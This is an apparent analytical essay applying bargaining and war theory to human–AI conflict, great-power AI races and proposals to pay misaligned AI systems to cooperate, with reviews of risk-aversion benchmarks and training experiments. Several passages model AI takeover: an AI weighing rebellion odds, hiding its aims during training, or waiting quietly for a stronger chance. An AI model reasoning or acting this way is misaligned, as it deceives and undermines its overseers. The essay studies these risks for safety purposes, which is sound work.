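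The damage would also depend on whether the two sides could agree on limits while fighting. Schelling argued that enemies limit wars by settling on obvious stopping places, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goldstein thinks many of these would be missing from a war between people and AI. An AI might have no civilians, cities or farmland to spare in exchange for sparing ours. Data centres may stand inside human cities, so even a narrow attack on an AI would kill many people.

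He illustrates the problem with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Both prefer a limited war, but each should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. Without an obvious stopping place, the two sides may find it hard to be that confident.

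A lack of limits on fighting mainly makes war worse, although Goldstein counts it among the causes of war. With these figures, two sides that expect a limited war will accept any division that gives each between 0.4 and 0.6. If they expect a total war, each will accept as little as 0.1, so the range widens to between 0.1 and 0.9. The lack of limits is most dangerous when the two sides start fighting for some other reason.

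Some of his remedies are meant to create the missing limits artificially. People and AI systems could publish lists that match each human city to a computing cluster, so that each side would know what it would lose by destroying one of the other's. Humanity could also give AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that a war might be about its borders. The idea is speculative, and territory would also strengthen whoever received it.

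### Why people and AI systems might misjudge each other

Goldstein gives seven reasons why it would be hard to say who would win:

- Tests of AI ability do not translate into a chance of military victory. Nobody knows what a score on a multiple-choice test implies about a war.
- Much of the fighting might be over information and control of the internet, and there is little record of wars of that kind.
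- Weapons that work on people may not work on AI systems. A biological weapon might do nothing to them.
- There would be no earlier war between people and AI to learn from, whereas human rivals have often fought before.
- Training produces strategies that no programmer wrote, so people have little insight into how an AI would pursue its goals.
- AI systems can behave in surprising ways in situations unlike those in which people trained and tested them.
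- AI systems might make decisions in nanoseconds, and it is hard to say how much that speed would help them.

Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles.

Goldstein accepts that uncertainty alone does not prevent a settlement, since both sides might be equally unsure and arrive at the same estimate. But he expects them to disagree, partly because people and AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently. Both may also bluff, and a bluff is harder to detect when nobody has a good estimate to compare it with.

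His remaining reason is human overconfidence. People who think of AI systems as tools may not realise that they could lose, or that an AI could bargain. They would in effect put their chance of winning at 1. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, they would concede no more than a fifth of it. An AI that put its chance of winning above a quarter would need more than that, so no settlement would satisfy both sides.

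These arguments seem strongest for a first conflict, when neither side has experience to correct its judgement. They are weaker if AI also improves people's judgement. Rendall and colleagues mention the hope that advanced AI would be less prone than people to emotional and cognitive errors, and would help monitor arms agreements. Goldstein recommends better measurement of military abilities, war games that include AI systems, more research into how these systems work internally, and designing them to analyse evidence much as people do.

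Better measurement could settle a disagreement about today's odds of winning, but it could also reveal that one side is about to become much stronger. That would give the other side a reason to fight before the odds change.

### When one side expects to grow weaker

Suppose a prize yields 1 now and 9 later. A declining party would win a war today with probability 0.5, the winner would keep everything, and fighting would cost it 0.5. War now is worth

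0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5

to it. If it waits, its chance of winning falls to 0.1. To keep the peace, the rising party can hand over the whole 1 today, but it cannot yet hand over the 9. Once the 9 arrives, it has no reason to concede more than the declining party could get by fighting then, which is 0.1 × 9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The declining party can therefore count on at most 1.4 from peace, and it fights.

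A promise of 3.5 later would have been enough to prevent the war, and the rising party would gladly have made it. But the declining party can't rely on that promise, because the rising party would be better off breaking it. If the declining party's chance of winning fell only to 0.45, it could expect 3.55 later, and peace would be worth up to 4.55, slightly more than war.

These figures assume the rising party will make the final offer in the later period. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen, 2021) makes a similar assumption in a model of trade conflict. Powell uses a more generous test, which counts everything the rising party would later concede to avoid war. If fighting would also cost the rising party 0.5, it would concede up to 1 more than the declining party's minimum.

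| Declining party's later chance of winning | Most it can get if the rising party later concedes the minimum | Most it can get if the rising party later concedes all it would |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.4 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| 0.45 | 4.55 | 5.55 |

War now is worth 4.5, so a fall to 0.1 or 0.3 leads to war on either assumption. After a fall to 0.4, peace depends on who can dictate terms later.

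Much of the risk of war comes from the prize arriving late. If the prize yielded 9 now and 1 later, war now would still be worth 4.5 to the declining side, but the rising side could hand over up to 9 immediately. Even a fall in the declining side's chance of winning to 0.1 would then not cause a war. An AI transition could be more dangerous because it could combine a rapid shift in power with resources that mostly lie in the future.

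Under a general rule that Powell derives, parties that care about the future almost as much as the present fight if the fall in one side's chance of winning, multiplied by the share of the prize that survives a war, is larger than the share the war destroys. A fall of more than 0.25 is enough if war destroys 20% of the prize, and a fall of more than about 0.05 is enough if it destroys 5%.

Liu and Wen find that a rising state can sometimes prevent a war by keeping the prize small for a while. They argue that trade barriers did this between the United States and China before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Suppose that in the worked case a war would stop the growth, so that the winner got 1 now and only 2 later. War would then be worth 1 to the declining party, less than the 1.4 it could get from peace. War against a rising AI power could similarly stop growth if most of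 the later wealth depended on systems that an attacker would destroy or could not operate.

#### Bargaining over power itself

People and AI systems might dispute whether an AI may improve itself, or whether people may keep an off switch for it. Any concession on these questions changes each side's chance of winning a war. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even limited permission to improve gives the AI more power.

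Powell's analysis suggests that a shift in power might still be peaceful if it happens in small steps. He reports a result of Fearon's in which a rising state makes repeated demands and grows stronger with each concession, yet its opponent never fights. Each concession changes the odds so little that the opponent does no worse by accepting than by going to war. Bargaining is sure to break down only if a single concession greatly raises the rising state's probability of winning, which Powell puts at an increase of 0.25 or more when war destroys a fifth of the prize.

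Even with this result, the side that is losing power may end up with very little. Goldstein also expects AI abilities to arrive in jumps, because some have appeared suddenly as developers trained larger models. He would limit the growth of AI capabilities and the use of AI to improve AI, which would make large jumps less likely.

### Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI project?

A state that expects its rival to build superintelligence first is in the declining party's position. States have sometimes acted on this kind of fear, as some historians think Germany did in 1914. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons.

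The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang apply the idea to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect rivals to sabotage the AI projects of a state that seems close to dominance, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In the worked case, sabotage that kept the lagging party's later chance of winning at 0.5 would make peace worth up to 5 to it, so sabotage would be better than war if it cost less than 0.5.

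If each side could disable the other's AI, neither could break away without a much larger lead. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares such arrangements to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. But an arrangement like this requires each side to see what the other is building, and Forethought warns that a state might be able to develop the key technologies in secret.

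Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would launch a preventive war. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail to eliminate the rival's programme, since nobody knows whether cyberattacks would be enough. Bombing data centres in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless.

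They do not think these reasons are conclusive. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Competition over AI could also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war, even if neither government planned to attack the other's laboratories. According to Patell and Guest, Hendrycks and his co-authors consider preventive conflict more likely than other writers do, and Burdette and colleagues at the research organisation RAND consider it less likely.

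The argument for doubt seems convincing while superintelligence is uncertain and distant. Clear evidence would weaken it, because a government would then have less reason to dismiss the danger and less time to find another answer.

### Persuading a rival that it will be safe

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, or "trample" them. Suppose a rival expects a payoff of 1 if the United States leaves it alone, −9 if it is trampled, and −1 if it starts a war now and risks a nuclear exchange. It will attack only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above one in five.

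That chance depends on whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States would get one, and whether it would use it in this way. The rival is unsure about all three. If it gives each a 60% probability, given the ones before it, the chance of being trampled is about 22% and it attacks. If reassurance lowers only the last probability to 50%, the chance is 18% and it waits. So Patell and Guest think restraint may be useful even though no promise can remove all doubt.

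The promise still has to hold in a future where the United States is far stronger. Patell and Guest think a cost that looks large today, such as a damaged reputation, might seem trivial compared with what a state could gain from overwhelming power. An aggressive government could therefore make the promise now and break it later. Leaders also change, and a leader with good intentions may lose them as dominance comes within reach.

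American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Patell and Guest therefore also consider ways to make trampling difficult or impossible, but they say some of the more effective ones depend on technology that does not yet exist. They think their measures would probably not be enough if rivals are sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it against them.

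### Racing, pausing and what the loser loses

States could avoid some of these dangers by not racing to superintelligence. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, two states each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for both. If both consider losing control of AI bad enough, each does better by pausing whatever the other does. If their fear is moderate, each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause.

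A race is most likely when the two states are almost level, since a small burst of effort could then decide who wins. Each may race even while accepting that it could end in disaster. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. But Rendall and colleagues do not think China is clearly racing now, and they warn that American talk of a race could provoke one.

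Roussel and colleagues also find that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner has a smaller advantage over the loser. A state that expects a settlement to give it a reasonable share even if it comes second has less reason to cut corners on safety or attack the leader.

### Agreeing on shares before anyone knows who will lead

Forethought argues that great powers should try to divide future resources while each still has a fair chance of coming out ahead. In its example, the United States and China each have 10 units of resources and an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units, and the loser will be left with 1.

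Forethought assumes that each state values resources by their order of magnitude, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Each then regards the gamble as no better than a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal division would give each 5,000.

With an even chance of winning, each state would therefore accept as little as 1% of the prize. That minimum rises with a state's chance of winning, to about 40% at a 90% chance and about 91% at a 99% chance. Once everyone knows who will win, the winner has no reason to give up anything. Both states would accept an equal split as long as each one's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%.

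The gain from settling depends heavily on how the states value resources. A risk-neutral state with an even chance of winning would demand half of the prize, so an equal split would give it almost nothing extra unless the deal also avoided a costly war. Both states also have to be uncertain about who would win, because if each were 95% sure of winning, each would refuse an equal split.

Early agreement does not by itself solve the problem of shifting power. In the worked case, the rising party would have accepted a fair division in advance and broken it later. Forethought's main answer is for both sides to grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations, so that neither becomes strong enough to ignore the other. This would keep the declining party's chance of winning near 0.45 instead of letting it fall to 0.1. It works only if each side can observe the other's growth, no single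 violation is decisive, and both care enough about the future.

Advanced AI might make other forms of enforcement possible. Each state could give an AI system the power to retaliate, and the system would carry out the agreed response even when its makers no longer wanted it to. The two states could also build a joint, AI-controlled military force strong enough to punish either of them. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination would work, but accepts that leaders may find these arrangements too strange or untested to trust.

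Forethought's main worry about early deals is that people would make enormous and nearly irreversible decisions before they understood what they were giving up. A time limit would reduce that risk. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know what the continent's resources would be worth. But a temporary agreement lets the stronger side demand new terms when it expires, so both sides may race to be the stronger one by then.

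## How would the values of rival parties change the smallest share each accepts?

Suppose that, whatever its aims, the weaker party has a 0.3 chance of winning a war and loses a tenth of what victory is worth to it by fighting. If it gains equally from every extra unit of the prize, the smallest share it accepts is 0.2, as before. Now suppose it wants only to preserve one small region, so it gains equally from each unit up to 1% of the prize and nothing from the rest. War is still worth a fifth as much to it as victory, but so is a fifth of that 1%. The smallest share it accepts is therefore 0.002, a hundred times smaller.

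### Limited and unlimited aims

Strength and costs hardly change the smallest share a party accepts when it wants so little. If war cost this party nothing, it would need 0.003. If it were also certain to win, it would need 0.01. A stronger party that had misjudged this party's chances and costs could therefore still keep the peace by giving it 0.01, far less than it would have to give to insure against misjudging an opponent with unlimited aims.

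As the prize grows, the gap widens between what parties with limited and unlimited aims will accept. If war does the same damage, the smallest share a party with unlimited aims accepts rises towards its chance of winning. A party with limited aims still needs the same amount, which is now a smaller share of the prize.

| Size of the prize | Minimum with unlimited aims | Minimum with limited aims |
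|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| 10 times larger | 0.29 | 0.0002 |
| 100 times larger | 0.299 | 0.00002 |

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) suggests that many people's aims would require only a small share of the resources in space. An egoist may want one immortal copy of herself, or five or ten in case some fail. People who care about the survival of the human race could secure it with a tiny part of those resources. The egoist has almost no chance of winning control of everything, but a settlement could give her all she wants, so the value she can expect from settling depends almost entirely on whether the settlement holds.

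Limited aims don't always lead to small demands. Somebody who wants to live forever has to worry about what her neighbours might do in a thousand years, so she may ask for weapons and territory to protect herself. The smallest share she would accept then depends on how much power she thinks she needs to be safe, which could be a lot.

Some aims make a party more demanding than a risk-neutral one. Tomasik imagines an agent who believes that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give this agent only a quarter of the value, so it would rather have an even chance of everything. In the running example it would need a share of about 0.45, because 0.45 squared is about 0.2. A risk-neutral stronger party will concede only 0.4, so the two would have to draw lots to avoid a war. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

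### Caring how a rival uses its share

An actor may also care about its rival's share of the prize. Let k be the ratio of its loss from each unit the rival holds to its gain from each unit it holds itself. If k is 1, the loss and the gain are equal. If k is negative, the actor gains from the rival's share because it partly agrees with the rival's aims.

A settlement that gives this actor x leaves 1 − x to the rival, so it is worth x − k(1 − x). If it fights, it has a chance p of getting everything and a chance 1 − p of seeing the rival get everything, and it pays c. At its minimum the two are equal:

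x − k(1 − x) = p − k(1 − p) − c

x(1 + k) = p(1 + k) − c

x = p − c/(1 + k).

Every unit that changes hands now matters 1 + k times as much, because the actor gains it and the rival loses it. The cost of fighting stays the same, so it counts for less by comparison. By the same reasoning, the stronger party's ceiling is p + c/(1 + k), where c and k are that party's own values. In the running example, if both parties have the same k, the range changes as follows.

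| Loss per unit the rival holds, k | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (half shares the rival's aims) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0 (indifferent) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Dislike of the rival never eliminates the range of settlements that both parties prefer to war if they are risk-neutral, because c/(1 + k) stays above zero. But when k is 9, an error of 0.02 in estimating the odds could lead to war. If a weaker party instead values its rival's share two thirds as much as its own (k = −2/3), it would accept a settlement that gave it nothing.

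Dislike of a rival's plans matters most to the very weak. A party with a 0.05 chance of winning and a cost of 0.1 would accept a share of zero from a rival whose plans it didn't care about. If its dislike, k, is above 1, it will fight rather than accept zero, and at a k of 3 it needs a share of 0.025. A dominant party that has safely ignored a small group for years could start a war by announcing a use of its resources that the group finds appalling.

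An actor that can use very little may still have a high minimum if it cares what others do with the rest. Tomasik counts negative utilitarians, who care above all about reducing suffering, among those with modest needs, because they would want only some computing power to study the problem. But they would also mind any suffering that other people caused with the remaining resources. Suppose such a group can use only 1% of the prize, which it values at 1, and that a rival's control of everything would be ten times as bad for it, with the harm proportional to the rival's share. If the group has a 30% chance of winning a war and loses 0.1 by fighting, war is worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 = −6.8 to it. A settlement that gave it 1% would be worth 1 − 0.99 × 10 = −8.9, so it would fight. It needs 22% of the prize to accept a settlement, mainly to keep those resources away from the rival.

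The rival could instead change what it does with its own share. In another of Tomasik's examples, a robotics company trains its robots with a very effective algorithm that makes them suffer, and campaigners want a ban. After a long fight, the two sides agree that the company may use the algorithm only if it shows an ethics committee a clear need for it.

Restraint like this can replace a share of the prize. In the running example, a weaker party with a k of 1 needs a share of 0.25 if the stronger party does as it likes. Suppose the stronger party offers to halve the harm while peace lasts, but would cause all of it after winning a war. Peace with no share is then worth −0.5 to the weaker party, the same as war (0.3 − 0.7 − 0.1 = −0.5). The promise is worth as much to the weaker party as a quarter of the prize, provided it trusts the stronger party. A rival that took up a harmful practice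 only to win concessions for stopping it would be practising extortion.

### Compatible aims

Tomasik's main example is a contest between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals even if most habitats disappear. Whichever side first controls a sufficiently advanced AI will get its way everywhere, and each side has an even chance of winning. If victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, the contest has an expected value of 50 for each side.

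The welfarists could propose to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that large animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species and add lifelike robots and simulations that don't suffer. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60% as good as complete victory. Each side then gets 60 for certain instead of an expected 50 from fighting.

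He counts no cost of fighting here, so the gain from settling comes entirely from differences in how the two sides rank the animals. The welfarists care about the number that suffer, while the ecologists care about diversity and about large, majestic animals. Each can give up what matters least to it and most to the other. If the sides ranked everything in exactly opposite order, one would lose a point for each point the other gained, and without a cost of fighting neither would gain by settling.

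Tomasik illustrates this with a curve on which the ecologists get 100 − W²/100 when the welfarists get W. Suppose the running example's odds and costs apply and the welfarists are the weaker party. War is then worth 20 to them, and the ecologists can give them 20 and keep 96, compared with 80 if their aims were directly opposed. The ecologists' own war payoff is 60, so they would concede up to about 63 to the welfarists, compared with 40 under opposed aims. Each side's minimum is the same as before when measured by its own values, but the other side gives up much less to provide it.

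Rivals may also need different resources. Someone who wants to make paperclips needs planets with iron and carbon, while someone who wants to run simulations of happy lives needs energy from stars, so they can trade one for the other. Rivals who need the same resources may gain from combining their products. For example, a paperclip maker might have a two-thirds chance of defeating a staple maker. If both are risk-neutral and neither cares about the other's product, dividing the resources two to one benefits them only by avoiding the losses from fighting. But if the staple maker finds a way to fit paperclips inside its staples, both could also gain by making the combined product.

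Suppose that, only as part of a settlement, the staple maker will use its share in a way that gives the paperclip maker half as much as it would get from using those resources itself. The paperclip maker will then accept as little as a third of the resources instead of two thirds, because 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. The staple maker can therefore ask for twice as much, even though it is no stronger than before.

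When a party regards something as sacred, its willingness to compromise depends on the kind of offer as well as the size. Tomasik notes that offering people money to give up a sacred value seems to make them less willing to compromise, but that they are more willing if the other side gives up something sacred too.

### How much would an AI need?

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) applies the theory to an AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended. The AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible, thinks it has an even chance of taking over the universe, and would end up with nothing if it failed. If it is risk-neutral, it will cooperate only if promised more than half the universe, even if it is sure that people will keep the promise. If it is only 51% sure, it must be promised about 98%.

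Forethought proposes that companies train AI systems to value extra resources less and less. In its main example, an AI's satisfaction from wealth of w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

The AI's satisfaction rises from 0 toward 1 without reaching it. The first $100 gives it 63% of the maximum, and $500 gives it more than 99%. It would take a sure $40 over an even chance of $100, because that chance is worth about $38 to it. Taking over the universe is worth almost exactly 1, so an even chance of takeover is worth about 0.5.

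If the AI is 51% sure that people will pay, an offer of x is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) to it, which passes 0.5 when x is about $394. In general, the offer has to exceed

(1/α) × ln(q/(q − p)),

where p is the AI's estimate of its chance of a successful rebellion, q is its estimate of the chance that people will pay, ln is the natural logarithm, and α measures how strongly the AI dislikes risk (0.01 in the example). The table gives the necessary payment, rounded up to the next dollar.

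| Chance that people will pay | Rebellion succeeds 30% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | $89 | $394 | No payment is enough |
| 60% | $70 | $180 | No payment is enough |
| 95% | $38 | $75 | $295 |
| 99% | $37 | $71 | $240 |

The size of the universe doesn't appear in the formula because this AI's satisfaction has an upper limit. Diminishing returns alone would not make the size irrelevant. An AI with the square-root curve from the earlier example also dislikes risk, but with an even chance of success and complete trust in the offer, it would still accept no less than a quarter of the universe.

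If the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year, $394 equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. An AI with an α 10,000 times smaller would need about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which Forethought thinks could still be worth paying for a very capable system. Developers don't need to hit an exact level of risk aversion, but they could make an AI too risk-averse. With an α of 0.1, an AI that could steal $10 with a 99% chance of success would value the theft at 0.63. It would value an honest job with a 51% chance of payment at no more than 0.51, however large the payment, so it would steal.

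An AI would accept less to do a single task than to give up rebelling. Suppose solving a safety problem for people would lower the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. The payment matters to the AI only in the 51% of cases where it doesn't take over. A risk-neutral AI would need almost 2% of the universe, and the AI with an α of 0.01 would need $1.99.

#### Where no payment is enough

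No promised share is enough if the AI thinks its rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to keep their promise. By the earlier rule for doubted promises, a risk-neutral AI would then need more than the whole universe. Risk aversion therefore lowers the share an AI will accept but doesn't make a deal possible where trust is too low. An AI that is 99.9% sure of success will cooperate only if it is even surer that it will receive its share.

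That much trust would be hard to create. People control almost everything an AI sees, some will make it fake offers, and society may change completely before a deferred payment is due. Forethought proposes paying from the start, keeping a public record of payments, and using certain channels only for genuine offers. A small price also helps, because an AI can more easily believe that people will hand over a few hundred dollars than half the universe.

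The AI must also be risk-averse about its underlying aims. A developer could train it to want points, which cost nothing to award, and to be cautious about gambles over them, but it would still have a reason to rebel if it also wanted paperclips and was risk-neutral about them. Forethought therefore recommends paying in money or computing time, which an AI can use for almost any aim, and expects that training an AI to be cautious about these would also shape its underlying aims.

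### How recent models treat gambles

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured how cautious language models are. In one test, a model chose between an even chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount of between 5 and 15. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The last figure counts as risk-neutral because the sure amounts rose one token at a time. The researchers think newer models increasingly just calculate the average result and choose whichever option is higher.

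Several models became more cautious when the gamble involved more money. They chose between a sure amount and a gamble with equal chances of paying half or one and a half times an average amount. When the average was $10, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would accept about 5% less than the average to avoid the gamble. At $10 million, those two would accept about 15% less, Claude Sonnet 5 about 24% less and GPT-5.6 Sol about 8% less. Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout.

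This is far less caution than Forethought's proposal requires. Opus 5 would want about $8.5 million to give up an even chance of $5 million or $15 million, while the AI with an α of 0.01 would accept about $5,000,070.

Some models' answers also depended on how the researchers asked the question. Opus 5's answer to the token question moved by up to 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time. The paper's table shows that Opus 5 was less stable than its competitors, although the text describes it as more stable. Opus 5 would accept about 8 tokens on behalf of a person but 9.1 for itself, so it was more cautious for the person. A test in which a model advises a human investor could therefore overstate the model's caution about its own resources.

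Most models became more cautious when the researchers told them that the tokens would determine something else, such as how many extra processor cores the recipient would get. But the gambles were hypothetical, and all had even odds. Mikaelson and colleagues accept that such choices may not predict what a model would do as an agent with real opportunities. They also didn't separate dislike of risk from having little use for more of a resource, though either would lower the smallest share a model accepts.

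### Training models to prefer a sure payment

Nobody can safely let an AI practise on real chances to take over the world. A developer has to train it on small gambles and hope that its caution carries over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this with Qwen3-8B. Before training, the model chose a safe option called "Cooperate" in about 2% of questions with astronomical stakes. They then trained it only on low stakes, in several ways:

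| Method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Worked examples of risk-averse answers | About 70% |
| Worked examples, some with equally good options | About 70% |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs | 39% |

The model's caution carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, and the researchers found similar effects in larger and smaller models and in two other model families. They say the result is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable safeguard. A model that made the safe choice 70% of the time, independently on each occasion, would have less than a 3% chance of making it ten times in a row.

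Such training may teach a model to recognise a type of question instead of to be cautious. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, therefore described a character in statements such as "I am risk-averse", along with the curve to follow. They gave this description to one copy of each model and trained another copy to respond as the first did, using open-ended situations with no menus of numerical odds.

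They then changed the format of the test, for instance by putting the decision inside a longer piece of work or replacing numbers with words such as "likely". On these versions, the best character-trained copies of two Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, on average. Qwen models trained directly on gambles did so between 46% and 57% of the time. When there was no menu to choose from, the gamble-trained models often still used the answer format they had learned and put their whole budget into the gamble.

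Direct training did as well as the method or better in two Gemma models. The Qwen figures come from the best of twelve descriptions, which makes the method look better than it is. Most of the Qwen copies also took on the character much less fully than the Gemma copies did. One Gemma model became too cautious and turned down gambles it should have accepted.

Character training also made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards. This could raise or lower the smallest offer an AI would accept, because an impatient AI would place less value on a wage paid over many years but would also care less about the distant benefits of taking over.

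Neither experiment involved a model that was trying to hide its aims. An AI that already wanted vast resources and understood that it was in training could choose the sure payment every time, then rebel when it had a real opportunity. Forethought accepts this possibility but thinks an AI may learn caution quickly enough to acquire it before it can deceive its trainers. It cites an experiment in which GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices after one pass through 32 examples. Elliott Thornley, who wrote the Forethought paper with MacAskill, also worked on both training experiments, so independent replications would be useful.

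### Paying weaker AI systems early

The smallest payment an AI would accept to cooperate rises with its chance of a successful rebellion, so people should be able to offer weaker systems less. If an AI with an α of 0.01 is 51% sure of payment, it needs $394 when its chance of success is 50%, but only $11 when its chance is 5%. For a risk-neutral AI that fully trusted the offer, the same drop would reduce the share it needs from half the universe to 5%. Forethought adds that a weaker AI is more likely to suspect that an apparent opportunity is a test, which lowers its estimate of its chances. Such an AI could be an earlier generation, or the same system earlier in training, and it could help people make later systems safer.

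A weak AI could wait instead of rebelling now, a possibility this argument leaves out. Suppose it has a 5% chance today but thinks that it, or a successor with the same aims, will have a 40% chance if it keeps quiet. Its best alternative is then worth 0.4, and the necessary payment rises from $11 to $154. If it expects a later chance of 95%, no payment will be enough at the assumed level of trust. For a risk-neutral AI that fully trusted the offer, the smallest share it would accept would rise from 5% of the universe to 40%. Waiting is also risky for the AI, because further training might change its aims and its successors might not share them, so what it would accept in an early deal depends partly on whether it thinks its aims will survive.

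If copies of an AI don't care about payments to one another, each needs its own wage, and a million copies at 10 cents a day would cost $100,000 a day. Forethought recommends paying each copy tens, hundreds or thousands of times the minimum. The extra would protect against errors in estimating the AI's trust, its strength or its dislike of risk. People might also owe it to the AI, if the AI has interests that matter morally.

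Critics may object that paying a hostile AI would help it rebel. Forethought compares the payments to expensive wine that a dictator gives his generals. The generals already command troops, so the wine does little to help them stage a coup, but it may make them less inclined to try. This argument is convincing for an AI paid 10 cents a day, but less so for one that needs $1,000 a day or for thousands of copies that pool their wages.

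An AI with strong risk aversion may also be dangerous if it cares about more than its own payments. Forethought considers an AI that values only human welfare and has become equally risk-averse about it. This AI might refuse instructions that would almost certainly do great good because they slightly raised the risk of a terrible future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse. Forethought therefore advises companies against giving an AI both such strong risk aversion and an unrestricted aim of maximising welfare.

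Finally, if a developer can win over an AI with a small payment, other people can too. Forethought replies that the AI would usually trust its developer more. An AI that is 51% sure of receiving $394 from its developer will turn down the whole universe from an outsider it trusts only 50%. But if it trusted the outsider 60%, $180 would win it over. The developer couldn't fix this by paying more, because even an unlimited offer at 51% trust is worth only 0.51 to the AI, and the outsider could beat that with $190.
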